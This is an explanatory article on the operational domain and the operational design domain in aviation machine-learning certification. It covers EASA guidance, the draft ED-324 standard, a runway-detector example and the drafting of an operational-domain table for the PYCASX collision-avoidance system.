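# Operational domain and operational design domain in aviation: stating operating conditions for an aircraft system and for its machine-learning component

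## What the two terms mean and which level each describes

In aviation guidance on machine learning, the operational domain (OD) is the set of operating conditions under which a whole system should work as intended. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the same flights at the level of the machine-learning component inside that system, and is the set of conditions for which engineers design that component.

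A collision-avoidance aid in a cockpit tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb, descend or stay level. Its operational domain (OD) covers the operating conditions as the pilot and the airline see them, such as the airspace and weather the aircraft flies through, the altitudes and speeds it reaches, and the kinds of traffic it meets. Inside the aid, a neural network picks the advisory from a handful of numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and their closing speed. Weather affects the network only by changing those numbers, for instance when rain degrades a sensor. The network's designers need to know which values can occur, in what combinations and how often, and they record this in the operational design domain (ODD).

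### The layers between aircraft and model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out both terms in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). Their meanings depend on how engineers divide an aircraft into layers.

The aircraft is the top level and contains systems, each a set of related parts that together perform a function. A system may divide into subsystems. In conventional design, the lowest level is the item, a single piece of hardware or software. For machine learning, EASA adds a level above the item, the ML constituent (EASA writes "AI/ML constituent"), which is a bounded group of items that supports one function of a subsystem. At least one of these items contains an ML model, the trained function that maps inputs to outputs. The others prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs.

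Those supporting items matter because they can change the data before it reaches the model. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) lists data cleanup, normalisation and feature computation as typical pre-processing. In the collision-avoidance aid, pre-processing might turn raw tracks into a distance and a closing speed, scaled to suit the network. The constituent would then receive tracks while the model receives scaled numbers, so a description of conditions written for one would have to be translated before it could be used for the other.

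Engineers do not yet agree on where the ML constituent's boundary lies. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment), is writing the industry's standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. In its slides for a US Federal Aviation Administration meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee allowed two arrangements. A constituent may contain whole items, as in EASA's scheme, or be one part of a single item. In the second arrangement, ordinary code and the ML constituent share one piece of software, so whoever writes the ODD must define the constituent's boundary within that software.

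The concept of operations (ConOps) is a level above all this and describes, from the users' side, who will operate the system, for which tasks and in which scenarios. EASA expects it to cover how the users and the system divide the work, and to include degraded modes as well as normal operation. A scenario is a sequence of actions that follows a triggering event in a given context. For example, another aircraft appears, the aid advises a climb, and the pilot climbs. The OD is the part of the ConOps that specifies the context.

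The method of checking also depends on the layer. The aircraft and its systems are still subject to development assurance, the established aviation method, which controls design errors by tracing the design to requirements and verifying it against them. At the constituent, where training data shape the behaviour, EASA adds learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. SAE International and EUROCAE call the constituent the transition point between the conventional process and the new one. The ODD describes operating conditions on the learning-assurance side of that transition.

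### EASA's definitions

In the glossary of Issue 02, EASA defines the OD as the conditions in which an AI-based system is specifically designed to work, consistent with the ConOps. It ties the term to an existing certification specification for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1309, under which applicants already identify "the aeroplane operating and environmental conditions". It also refers to a definition of foreseeable conditions that covers normal, non-normal and emergency operation. If pilots are to rely on the collision-avoidance aid after an engine failure, an OD that describes only normal operation would be incomplete.

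The ODD entry begins almost identically, with the ML constituent in place of the AI-based system, but adds that the ODD contains a set of operating parameters, "together with the range and distribution" within which the constituent is designed to operate. A parameter is one described condition, such as altitude or image brightness. Its range is the set of admissible values, and its distribution is how often those values occur. Fog, for example, may be admissible on an approach but rare. EASA also adds dependencies, which are rules for how the admissible range of one parameter varies with the value of another.

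EASA calls the ODD a refinement of the OD, but the ODD need not be a smaller region within the OD. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a constituent's domain may equal the system's OD, be smaller to keep the design feasible, or be larger to give some robustness at the edges. The ML model also has its own domain, which in practice may be smaller than the constituent's. If so, other parts of the constituent have to handle the inputs the model should not process.

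The OD and the ODD are both formal terms. EASA coined the OD as a formal term because it judged the existing way of capturing operating conditions too loose for AI-based systems. In its guidance on the ConOps, EASA refers to operating parameters for the OD and expects dependencies there "in order to define correlated ranges between some parameters", which is close to the wording of its glossary entry for the ODD. The OD is commonly described as the informal version of the ODD, perhaps because the OD's glossary entry mentions no parameters, ranges or dependencies, while the ODD's entry includes all three.

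A system can have a formal OD without containing any machine learning. Kaakai and colleagues use an aircraft's flight envelope as their example of an OD. The envelope is a region of permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). It already includes a dependency between parameters, because the permitted speeds vary with altitude. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, introduces a tabular definition language for formally specifying both the system's OD and the constituent's ODD.

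The ODD is more detailed than the OD because the two serve different purposes. The OD defines the conditions in which users may expect the system to work, and it is used in the safety assessment. The ODD guides the choice, collection and preparation of training data, and later the monitoring of inputs in service. EASA finds system-level detail too coarse for designing an ML model, especially for managing data and training. For example, EASA's glossary includes frequency distributions only for the ODD, although Kaakai and colleagues would record them at either level when relevant.

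Systems engineers, working with pilots and operators, tend to handle the OD day to day, while the people who build the constituent and its data sets tend to handle the ODD. The first group may well work for the aircraft manufacturer and the second for a supplier. The applicant, meaning the organisation that seeks approval, answers to EASA for both descriptions.

### Which texts have legal force

None of these definitions is legally binding yet. In Issue 02, EASA describes its objectives as a first usable set, not as definitive or detailed guidance. However, EASA may refer to the material in a Certification Review Item, a document it uses to settle questions within one certification project. It could therefore expect an applicant to use the OD and ODD well before they appear in a regulation.

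On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act has been in force since August 2024 and amends the EU's basic aviation regulation through its Article 108, but the aviation specifications remain a proposal. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September 2026, EASA had yet to issue its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

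EASA based the rulemaking on Issue 02, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, names the operational domain (OD) as one of the topics on which the Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) focuses.

On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and took comments until 12 August. Issue 02 covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people (Level 1) or team up with them (Level 2). The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties; symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge; and Level 3, advanced automation. EASA announced no change to the OD or the ODD.

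The OD seems likely to keep its system-level meaning. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asked for evidence that an AI-based system performs safely "within its declared operational domain". Level 3 may be harder to fit to the definition than the new learning techniques are, because Issue 02 derives the OD from a ConOps centred on end users, and some Level 3 operations would have no end user present.

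### Whether the industry standard has appeared

ED-324/ARP6983 is still an unpublished draft. The responsible working group, EUROCAE's WG-114, lists a target date of 31 December 2026 on its page. The earlier target was June 2026, as of August 2025, when the committee still had about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot to work through and planned a second ballot for March 2026.

The document's title has also changed, which can make it hard to recognise. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it a "process standard" for products implementing AI, the 2025 slides called it "guidelines", and the working group's page now gives the title as "Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning". EUROCAE plans the companion volumes of supporting information and use cases for June 2027, so the first edition will probably be published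 without them.

The committee's 2025 draft covers only models trained by supervised learning and frozen before use. For airborne equipment, it goes no higher than development assurance level C, on a scale where A is the most demanding. EASA's Issue 02 sets the same initial limit by excluding levels A and B. For air traffic management on the ground, however, the committee's draft extends to software assurance level 2, which EASA rules out for now. A developer of ground equipment could therefore follow the draft standard and still fall outside what EASA will initially accept.

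### One name for several levels

The term ODD came to aviation from the car industry, where it applies at a different level. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary for automated road vehicles, reproduces the definition from the standard ISO/SAE PAS 22736:2021. That definition covers the conditions under which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof" is designed to function. It describes the whole driving system, as a driver or passenger would experience it, so it is close to EASA's OD. EASA adapted its ODD definition from a related SAE road standard, J3016, and applied it to a component. FAME also lists "current operational domain" and "target operational domain" as synonyms for ODD, which adds slightly to the confusion.

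Kaakai and colleagues use "ODD" more broadly than EASA does. In their usage, the OD belongs to the end product, and when engineers allocate all or part of it to any lower layer of the design, the result is an ODD. They call it an MLCODD for the ML constituent and an MLMODD for the ML model. EASA's ODD is the same as their MLCODD, but the two usages differ for the subsystem. EASA's guidance on safety assessment uses "OD" there, while Kaakai and colleagues use "ODD".

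This difference in usage could outlast the 2023 paper. Kaakai co-chairs EUROCAE's working group, and the paper presents its concepts as reference terms for the coming standard, ED-324. If ED-324 adopts the broader sense, European applicants will work with a regulator and an industry standard that define "ODD" differently.

In another aviation usage, BSI's *Operational design domain taxonomy for a future flight aircraft system* (2024), also known as BSI Flex 1904, applies ODD to an automated, semi-autonomous or remotely piloted system on an aircraft, in UK airspace only. The road standards use the term at the same level. The document provides a vocabulary for describing conditions but does not cover how to create an ODD, assure its safety, or pass the conditions down to a component.

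| Source | What has an OD | What has an ODD |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | The product, or the AI-based system or subsystem | The ML constituent |
| Kaakai and colleagues | The end product | Any lower layer, including the ML constituent and the ML model |
| Road-vehicle standard, as given by FAME | No separate meaning | The driving automation system or one of its features |
| BSI | Not in its scope | The automated or remotely piloted system on an aircraft |

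The clash can cause confusion when companies exchange documents. Suppose a supplier of the collision-avoidance aid delivers an "ODD" that lists classes of airspace, weather and altitude limits. A manufacturer that follows EASA's usage might file it as the constituent's ODD and assume that someone has worked out the ranges of distance and closing speed for the network, even though nobody may have done so. Writing "ODD of the ML constituent" or "OD of the system" in full makes clear which is meant.

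## Why existing aviation practice is not formal enough for machine learning

Aviation engineers were recording operating conditions long before anyone proposed using a neural network in a cockpit. They record these conditions in several documents, each written for different readers.

At the start of a project, systems engineers ask airlines, pilots and other stakeholders what the aircraft has to do, how well it must perform in each phase of flight and what weather it will fly in. According to Kaakai and colleagues, the resulting operational requirements contain parameters and values that define the environment in which the system must work. The flight envelope is a familiar example.

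Regulators add conditions of their own. For flight through icing cloud, the certification rules for large aeroplanes specify the amount of liquid water in the cloud, the size of the droplets, the air temperature and how the three vary together. A newer part of the US rules, Appendix O, covers supercooled large droplets, which stay liquid below freezing and can freeze on parts of the wing that the ice protection does not reach. In June 2026, NASA's Glenn Research Center completed icing tests to help validate tools for Appendix O certification (Comoglio, 2026, *NASA Tests New Probes to Improve SLD Icing Certification Data*).

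Equipment also has to tolerate conditions inside the aircraft. The standard for environmental qualification tests, RTCA DO-160 (EUROCAE publishes it as ED-14), groups equipment by its location in the aircraft and sets test levels for conditions such as temperature, pressure, humidity and vibration. A laboratory exposes the equipment to those levels and checks that it still works.

If the design cannot handle some condition, the flight manual contains a limitation that the crew must obey. The FAA (2025) relied on this duty in an airworthiness directive, a mandatory order to correct an unsafe condition. The FAA left out EASA's instruction to inform crews of a manual change and have them fly accordingly, because US operating rules already required both.

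CS 25.1309 links these records by requiring equipment to perform as intended under the aeroplane's operating and environmental conditions. Under EASA's guidance, these conditions include the operating envelope from the flight manual and external conditions that an aeroplane could reasonably encounter, such as turbulence, lightning and precipitation. The list is open-ended, and engineers use judgement to decide what else to include.

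### Why this works when engineers write the behaviour

An altitude alerter warns the crew when the aircraft strays from the altitude the pilot selected. Suppose its requirement sets the threshold at 300 feet. A programmer writes code that compares the deviation with the threshold, a tester tries deviations of 299, 300 and 301 feet, and a reviewer traces the requirement to the code and back. Nobody has to test the alerter at every altitude, because the comparison works the same way at 5,000 feet as at 35,000.

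The code also shows which conditions matter. The alerter compares two numbers, the selected altitude and the actual one. Sunlight and runway paint cannot change its output, because neither enters the comparison. Temperature could, by disturbing the altimeter or the processor, but the qualification tests cover that. If the programmer adds a branch that no requirement calls for, the reviewer finds it when tracing the code to the requirements.

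Engineers can therefore leave much out of the description of operating conditions. The written rule also applies between the tested points, and other engineers can read it. According to AIA, the US aerospace industry's trade association, one principle of certification is that companies holding design approvals must demonstrate that they understand their designs and have mastered the tools and processes behind them.

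### EASA's two claims

In Issue 02, EASA introduces the operational domain (OD) because it considers the existing process "not as formal as required to deal with AI-based systems". It introduces the operational design domain (ODD) for a separate reason, which is that system-level detail is too coarse.

Either claim could be true without the other. A manufacturer might write a formal OD that gives a range for every parameter but omits image contrast, or it might give its data team detailed notes on lighting that include no ranges.

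In that passage, EASA attributes the need to the data that engineers use in training and the data that the system receives in operation, but does not explain exactly where the conventional record fails. The rest of the argument follows from how a model learns its behaviour.

### From sampled data to untested regions

Engineers do not write the rules that a trained model follows. They can require a runway detector to locate the runway to within a few metres, but the rule for doing so comes from training, which adjusts the model until it fits a set of examples. Engineers often choose machine learning for this reason. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives perception in degraded visual environments as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific conference likewise warns that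 passing requirements down through the design may not fully describe how a machine-learning system behaves.

The evidence about the model therefore has to come from data as well. Engineers run the model on test examples and count the errors. A few thousand examples stand in for every input the model will meet in service, which is reasonable only if they represent the conditions in which the detector will fly. Engineers cannot judge this until someone has stated those conditions. For example, a test set of summer approaches to large airports may be representative if the detector will be used only for such approaches, but not if it will also be used in winter or at small airports.

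A list of admissible conditions is still not enough, because an error rate is an average and depends on how often each condition occurs. If p(c) is the share of inputs that fall under condition c, and e(c) is the model's error rate under that condition, then

overall error rate = sum over all conditions c of p(c) × e(c).

A test set estimates this sum for the shares it contains. If the shares in service differ, the overall error rate can differ too, even though the model and its error rate under each condition are unchanged.

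The usual statistical estimates of generalisation, meaning performance on inputs the model has not seen, assume that the test data and the operational data are independent draws from one distribution. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner, Christensen and colleagues, treats generalisation as a probabilistic statement that holds only under this assumption, so its format for the ODD includes a column for the distribution of each parameter.

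Even a correctly calculated limit on a detector's error rate can be far too low if the test images don't represent the conditions in service. Suppose a detector misses the runway in 10 of 10,000 test images, each from a separate approach. The measured error rate is 0.1%, and a standard 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.17%. None of the test approaches was into a low sun, but 5% of approaches in service are, and on those the detector misses the runway 20% of the time. If its error rate on the other approaches is still 0.1%, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%, which is more than six times the upper limit.

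EASA's wording about generalisation has become more cautious. Aviation Today (2021) quoted an early EASA paper in which the main challenge was "providing guarantees" that training on sampled data would generalise to unseen operational data. In Issue 02, EASA asks for an adequate level of confidence instead. The later wording suits the statistics better, because nobody can guarantee in advance which distribution the operational data will come from.

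Engineers can find gaps in the data by comparing it with the parameters listed in the ODD, but if the ODD omits the sun's elevation, this check won't show that low values are missing. No requirement mentions low sun, so no test traces to it and no test failure reveals the omission. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for inputs that lie inside an ODD as written but would have been outside it if the engineers had listed one more parameter (air temperature, in their example). They warn that monitoring in operation may not detect such inputs either.

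### A runway detector for "daylight, visual conditions"

Suppose the specification of a camera-based runway detector gives its operating conditions only as "daylight, visual conditions". Aviation rules define day and night, and they define visual conditions by visibility and distance from cloud, so a pilot can tell from the specification when to use the detector. A real camera-based landing aid has only slightly more detailed conditions, which AINonline (2024) gives as hard-surface runways in daytime visual meteorological conditions.

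The data team then collects images on flights from May to August, in the middle of the day, to dry asphalt runways with fresh markings. Every image satisfies the specification, so a reviewer who checks the data set against it has no grounds to object. The detector also passes its tests.

In January, an aircraft approaches a wet concrete runway in daylight and excellent visibility, with the sun straight ahead, five degrees above the horizon. Glare washes out the markings, and the detector mistakes the edge of a taxiway for the edge of the runway, even though both the pilot and the data team kept to the specification.

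A hand-written detector might fail on the same approach, but engineers would have had a better chance of predicting the failure, because they could review its detection rule in the code, and a trained network has no such line of code. Hand-written detectors typically look for edges where the brightness changes by more than some threshold. A reviewer who sees the threshold can ask in what light the change at a runway edge would fall below it, and might think of low sun and wet concrete before anyone has flown in those conditions.

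A more formal OD would replace "daylight" with a minimum elevation of the sun and list the runway surfaces, wet and dry, so the data team would know to fly in winter. The team would still not know what images the model receives, because the same scene produces different images with different lenses and exposure settings. The ODD should therefore specify parameters of the image itself, such as the brightness, contrast and blur that Kaakai and colleagues mention, and give some idea of how often difficult values occur. If the manufacturer changes the camera, the ODD has to change, even though the OD can stay the same.

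### Descriptions that were already precise

Flight envelopes and icing rules are numerical, and both include dependencies between parameters, so "not as formal as required" is too harsh a description of aviation practice in general.

Collision avoidance goes further still by using encounter models, which describe statistically how two aircraft come close to each other, including their speeds, climb rates and turns, and how these vary together. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for example, has built such models from US radar recordings. Engineers draw large numbers of simulated encounters from a model and estimate how often an avoidance system would prevent a collision. An encounter model has ranges, dependencies and distributions, which are the main elements of EASA's ODD. Engineers were using these models before they considered neural networks for collision avoidance.

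Engineers of collision avoidance systems needed encounter models because a system's performance in a single encounter is weak evidence of its value. That value depends on how many collisions it prevents across all the traffic it meets, so its performance had to be measured statistically from the start. Machine learning also makes performance a statistical question for functions such as finding a runway, where engineers had less reason to build a statistical model of the conditions.

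Kaakai and colleagues similarly write that developing an OD or ODD is "itself not a new phenomenon" in aviation, and that the major change is the step from a description to the data collected for training. They also say that allocating an OD to layers containing machine learning is less well understood than ordinary allocation. In 2023 they found no rigorous process in aviation standards for developing and validating a constituent's ODD, or for verifying coverage of it. Their paper came out of the work on the new industry standard, so they had an interest in showing that one was needed. But Werner and colleagues also consider the existing standards insufficient, and attribute this to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

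EASA's claim about detail holds almost entirely despite these objections. A data team cannot determine which images to collect from a flight envelope or a manual limitation. Even an encounter model mainly describes how aircraft move, so engineers still have to work out what a particular sensor would report.

Existing aviation practice is too informal for machine learning only in that it lacks a single explicit list of operating parameters. It has many precise descriptions of operating conditions, but they are scattered across requirements, envelopes, test reports and manuals, and the guidance on CS 25.1309 leaves the outside conditions open-ended. Engineers can write code without such a list, but they need one to judge a data set, because they cannot check whether the data cover conditions that nobody has listed.

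Even so, a formal list can omit something important. The older icing rules were entirely formal, but they covered only the smaller droplets of ordinary cloud. In 1994, an ATR 72 airliner crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, after flying through freezing drizzle with larger droplets than those rules covered. All 68 people on board died. Twenty years later, the FAA added Appendix O to cover these larger droplets.

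Descriptions written for machine learning have gaps too. MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning in aviation, specified an ODD for collision avoidance with six parameters and a numerical range for each. Werner and colleagues object that this ODD gives no distributions for the parameters and has no parameter for aircraft type, so a data set that included helicopters would satisfy it. Their own ODD for the same task has more than twice as many parameters.

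However, they fill in its distribution column only for parameters with a constant value, and leave the others blank until the data are available. This could make the argument circular. If engineers take the distribution from the data set they collected, the data set will match it by construction, and the match is no evidence that conditions in operation will follow the same distribution.

### Aviation practice or road practice

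Werner and colleagues also complain that EASA's definition leaves unclear whether the OD rests only on existing aviation practice or also on the practice of other industries, such as car-making. They chose to draw on both.

The choice affects which conditions engineers think of. Aviation records tend to start with the aircraft, covering how high and fast it flies and how much cold or vibration its equipment can take. The road-vehicle standards start with the surroundings, which they sort into fixed scenery, environmental conditions such as weather, and dynamic elements such as other traffic. For the runway detector, the flight envelope supplies the altitude and speed of the approach, while a heading for scenery prompts engineers to consider runway surfaces, worn markings and nearby roads that look like runways.

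EASA's text favours aviation practice, since its passage on formality mentions only existing practice in "the aviation domain". But the passage does not rule out borrowing from the road standards, and borrowing seems safer for a system that depends on a camera. Werner and colleagues do not write a second OD from aviation practice alone for comparison, so how much the borrowing adds is still a matter of judgement.

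They find a similar ambiguity in the ODD. They are unsure whether EASA would let engineers specify it from data already collected, or only by deriving it from the system's functions and requirements. They took the second approach.

Some applicants have to settle these questions before EASA does. EASA states in its AI Roadmap 2.0 that its first two concept papers already apply to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project when the general rules are inadequate. A company in that position would benefit from agreeing its interpretation with EASA before paying for data collection.

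## Writing the operational domain from the concept of operations

The operational domain (OD) is part of the concept of operations (ConOps), so writing it starts with the people who will use the system, and the operating conditions follow from what they do. EASA's objectives specify what the ConOps and the OD must contain but do not prescribe a method for writing them. Werner and colleagues propose one, adapted from a general risk-based procedure for autonomous systems, and try it on PYCASX, a research collision-avoidance system. Werner's master's thesis, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), had already worked through the same example with a fuller ConOps.

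PYCASX imitates the ACAS X family, the newest generation of standard collision-avoidance systems. ACAS X looks up its advisories in tables that are too large for current avionics hardware, so PYCASX compresses the tables with neural networks. It can advise the pilots to climb or descend, turn left or right, or combine a vertical manoeuvre with a turn.

### Users, tasks and scenarios

Under EASA's objective CO-01, the applicant lists the end users with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about training. Under CO-02, the applicant adds each user's goals and high-level tasks. EASA wants these tasks described at the highest level at which the user and the system interact. For PYCASX, resolving a conflict with another aircraft would be a high-level task, but calculating the closest point of approach would not, because the pilots take no part in it.

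The users of PYCASX are the pilots. The system detects other aircraft, chooses an advisory and announces it. If the pilots decide they can follow it safely, they carry it out within five seconds. If the system cannot find a suitable advisory, they choose a manoeuvre themselves. Afterwards they report the incident to air traffic control. Werner does not specify the pilots' expertise and therefore rates CO-01 as only partly met.

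Under CO-04, the applicant writes the ConOps, including the division of tasks and a set of operational scenarios. In one of Werner's scenarios, an aeroplane is cruising from Friedrichshafen to Berlin when two other aircraft turn onto a collision course. The system advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute to avoid one and a gentle left turn to avoid the other. The pilots follow this advice for 20 seconds, until the system announces that the conflict is over.

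Degraded operation needs scenarios too. In Werner's degraded scenario, avoiding one approaching aircraft requires a descent and avoiding the other requires a climb. The system cannot choose between the two manoeuvres, so it alerts the pilots and displays both aircraft, and the pilots choose. Writing this scenario reveals a duty that the pilots don't have in normal operation.

However, all the equipment works in that scenario, and the flight stays inside the intended operating conditions. Werner also recommends scenarios outside those conditions, to show what happens then, but all three scenarios in the thesis stay inside them. A loss of GPS would be an obvious choice, because PYCASX depends on GPS for its own position and for the positions that other aircraft broadcast.

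### From scenarios to parameters and values

The next step is to extract the operating conditions from each scenario. ASAM, an association that standardises tools for automotive development and testing, explains the difference between conditions and scenarios in the concept paper for OpenODD, its language for describing operating conditions. A single-lane road with a T-junction and passenger cars is a set of conditions. Once someone specifies what the cars do there, it becomes a scenario. (ASAM calls the set of conditions an ODD and uses "operational domain" for the real world as it is, so its ODD corresponds to EASA's OD.)

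For the flight to Berlin, the engineer would leave out the manoeuvres and keep the airspace, flight rules, altitude, speeds, number of aircraft in conflict and means of detecting them. The engineer can also leave out the two cities, since the system's behaviour does not depend on them.

An engineer who only reads through the scenarios will probably miss some conditions, so Werner uses a six-layer checklist that researchers developed for urban traffic. In the aviation version, the layers are the structure of the airspace, permanent objects, temporary changes, aircraft, weather and atmosphere, and data and communication. The temporary changes layer led Werner to consider temporary flight restrictions, which close an area to traffic for a while. They are not in the OD because a last-resort system does not need them to choose an advisory. Descriptions of the system being replaced are another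 source, since many of its operating conditions may still apply.

The engineer then arranges the conditions in a taxonomy, a hierarchy of parameters under a few headings, and gives each parameter a value. The engineer starts with the values in the ConOps, which seldom covers every parameter. The PYCASX ConOps, for example, specifies no maximum speed. Werner took one from ED-313, a EUROCAE document on the operating environment of systems that detect and avoid traffic. ED-313 limits other aircraft to 600 knots and a horizontal acceleration of 1.5 g.

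Experts can refine the result further. Pilots and systems engineers may notice missing conditions, and machine-learning specialists can point out conditions that current models cannot handle. These problems are much easier to address before anyone has collected data.

### Why the two documents change together

Refining the OD adds conditions that were not in any scenario, so the engineer has to check the OD against the ConOps again. If a new condition changes who does what, the engineer has to do more than add a row to the OD.

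For example, the PYCASX OD allows remote pilots as well as pilots on board, but no scenario in the ConOps includes a remote pilot. A remote pilot would receive the advisory over a data link, and any delay on the link would use up part of the five seconds allowed for a response. The link could also fail during an encounter. The ConOps therefore needs a scenario with a remote pilot, a degraded scenario in which the link fails, and an entry for remote pilots in the list of users, with their own training. The new scenarios would in turn add link delay to the OD as a parameter. The revision is finished only when a complete pass through both documents changes neither.

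The same check in the other direction finds conditions in the ConOps that are missing from the OD, such as the five-second response. If the manufacturer later allowed eight seconds, the OD would not change, although the system would have to give its advisories earlier.

The general description of PYCASX and the OD both include visual flight, but every scenario takes place under instrument flight rules. Pilots flying visually look out for other aircraft and may already be turning when an advisory arrives. EASA considers a precise ConOps essential for collecting representative data. Without a visual-flight scenario, for example, the data team may not realise that it needs data on how aircraft behave in visual flight.

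A simple way to check is to draw up a grid of scenarios against OD parameters. Every parameter should matter in at least one scenario, and every condition in a scenario should have a parameter.

### Two ways of grouping parameters

Werner and colleagues use the road standards' headings of scenery, environment and dynamic elements, taken from ISO 34503. Scenery includes fixed things that change state, such as a flashing airport beacon. Environment includes weather and connections to outside infrastructure, such as satellite positioning. Dynamic elements include other traffic, the system's own vehicle and its performance limits.

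Kaakai and colleagues describe a different grouping of parameters, which they call typical in practice. Environmental parameters, such as temperature, wind and dust, describe conditions outside the aircraft. Operational parameters, such as altitude, Mach number and pitch, describe the aircraft itself. System health parameters specify whether the system must keep working after sensor failures, damage or gradual deterioration.

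The groupings differ mainly in which conditions they prompt an engineer to consider. In the table below, "no prompt" means that a condition fits under a heading but is not among Kaakai and colleagues' examples.

| Condition | Scenery, environment, dynamic elements | Environmental, operational, system health |
|---|---|---|
| Icing, turbulence | Environment | Environmental |
| Airspace class, terrain | Scenery | Environmental, no prompt |
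| Other aircraft | Dynamic elements | Environmental, no prompt |
| Own altitude and speed | Dynamic elements | Operational |
| Satellite positioning | Environment | Environmental, no prompt |
| Failed sensor or actuator | No clear place | System health |
| Pilots' training and response time | No clear place | No clear place |

The road-vehicle headings tend to omit failures, and the PYCASX OD has no row for any failure on board. It does require the aircraft to be able to climb or descend at 2,000 feet per minute. An airliner that loses an engine at cruising altitude usually cannot hold that altitude, so this requirement probably rules out engine failure. But readers have to infer this, and pilots would want to know it.

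Engineers who use Kaakai and colleagues' headings are more likely to overlook other traffic and fixed surroundings, which would be a serious omission for collision avoidance. Neither grouping has an obvious place for the people who operate the system, although the ConOps starts with them. Werner and colleagues list the type of pilot as a property of the aircraft.

It makes sense to lay out the OD with one grouping, use the other as a checklist, and add a heading for people. Aviation has no single standard taxonomy, and Werner and colleagues doubt that one could cover uses as different as air traffic management and aircraft maintenance. Werner wrote in his thesis that he knew of no effort in aviation comparable to the road standards, but thought similar work might start as aviation systems become more autonomous.

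A taxonomy is also only part of what an OD needs. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), by Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues, distinguishes the taxonomy, which contains the parameters and their ranges, from the ontology, which describes how the parameters influence one another.

### The table format and unlisted conditions

Werner and colleagues write the OD as a table, also based on ISO 34503, so that pilots and engineers can both read it. Each row has a top-level heading, one or more subheadings, a qualifier, the parameter, its value and its unit. The value can be a number, an interval or a set of categories.

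The qualifier is either "include" or "exclude". "Include" means that the system can function under the condition, in any combination with the other included values. "Exclude" means that the system is not designed to function under the condition, so the crew must not use it or must switch it off. Because the format cannot express dependencies between conditions, the rows for altitude and airspeed together allow an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with zero airspeed.

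Any parameter not in the table is assumed to have no effect on the system. Werner adds that such parameters can count as part of the OD and need no monitoring in operation. This keeps the table short, since it doesn't have to include parameters such as the colour of the aircraft or the number of passengers.

The rule also means that a dangerous condition left out by mistake is treated as if it had been approved. GPS spoofing, in which a false signal makes a receiver report the wrong position, has no row in the PYCASX OD. An aircraft with a spoofed receiver still uses GPS and still broadcasts its position, so it satisfies every row on positioning and communication. Under the rule, spoofing is inside the OD and needs no monitoring, although it could lead PYCASX to steer the aircraft towards the traffic it is trying to avoid.

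Werner and colleagues require developers to validate the assumption that unlisted parameters have no effect. Developers can do this for a parameter they considered and left out, such as temporary flight restrictions, but not for one they never thought of.

ASAM recommends the opposite default. It calls a description "permissive" if unmentioned conditions are allowed and "restrictive" if they are not, and it prefers restrictive descriptions in most cases. Under a permissive rule, an empty OD table would mean that the system works everywhere. ASAM quotes a 2020 report from MUSICC, a project that catalogued driving scenarios, which argues that nobody can have specifically designed a system for a feature they did not foresee. Such a feature should therefore count as outside the ODD.

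A restrictive rule has drawbacks too. Flights always involve conditions that nobody has listed, so a strict reading would put every flight outside the OD. ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. The rule also helps little in flight, because a monitor cannot detect a condition for which it has no parameter.

The restrictive rule's main advantage during review is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the system best and wants the approval. The developer has to show that volcanic ash is harmless before claiming that the system works in it, whereas under the permissive rule a reviewer has to think of ash before anyone asks whether it matters.

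One remedy would be to keep the table and add a third qualifier, "no effect", with a short reason in each row that uses it. Temporary flight restrictions would get such a row. Reviewers could then tell conditions the engineers had judged harmless from those they had overlooked, and could treat any unlisted condition as outside the OD until someone had assessed it.

The format also leaves it unclear whether some values are inside the OD. In an example from air traffic control, Werner includes the Airbus A320 and A310 and excludes rotorcraft such as helicopters. A Boeing 737 is in neither row. It is presumably outside the OD, but the rule on unlisted parameters doesn't settle this, because aircraft type is a listed parameter.

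### The operational domain of PYCASX

The full OD for PYCASX has 37 rows, three of which are exclusions. Many rows repeat the same range for the user's own aircraft and for other aircraft, so a shorter version can combine them.

| Heading | Qualifier | Parameter | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Include | Airspace class | C |
| Scenery | Include | Flight rules | Instrument, visual |
| Scenery | Include | Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft |
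| Scenery | Include | Latitude and longitude | Worldwide |
| Scenery | Include | Route type | Free route airspace |
| Scenery | Exclude | Geography, structures | Any |
| Environment | Exclude | Adverse weather conditions | Any |
| Environment | Include | Positioning | GPS |
| Environment | Include | Communication | ADS-B, range at least 20 NM |
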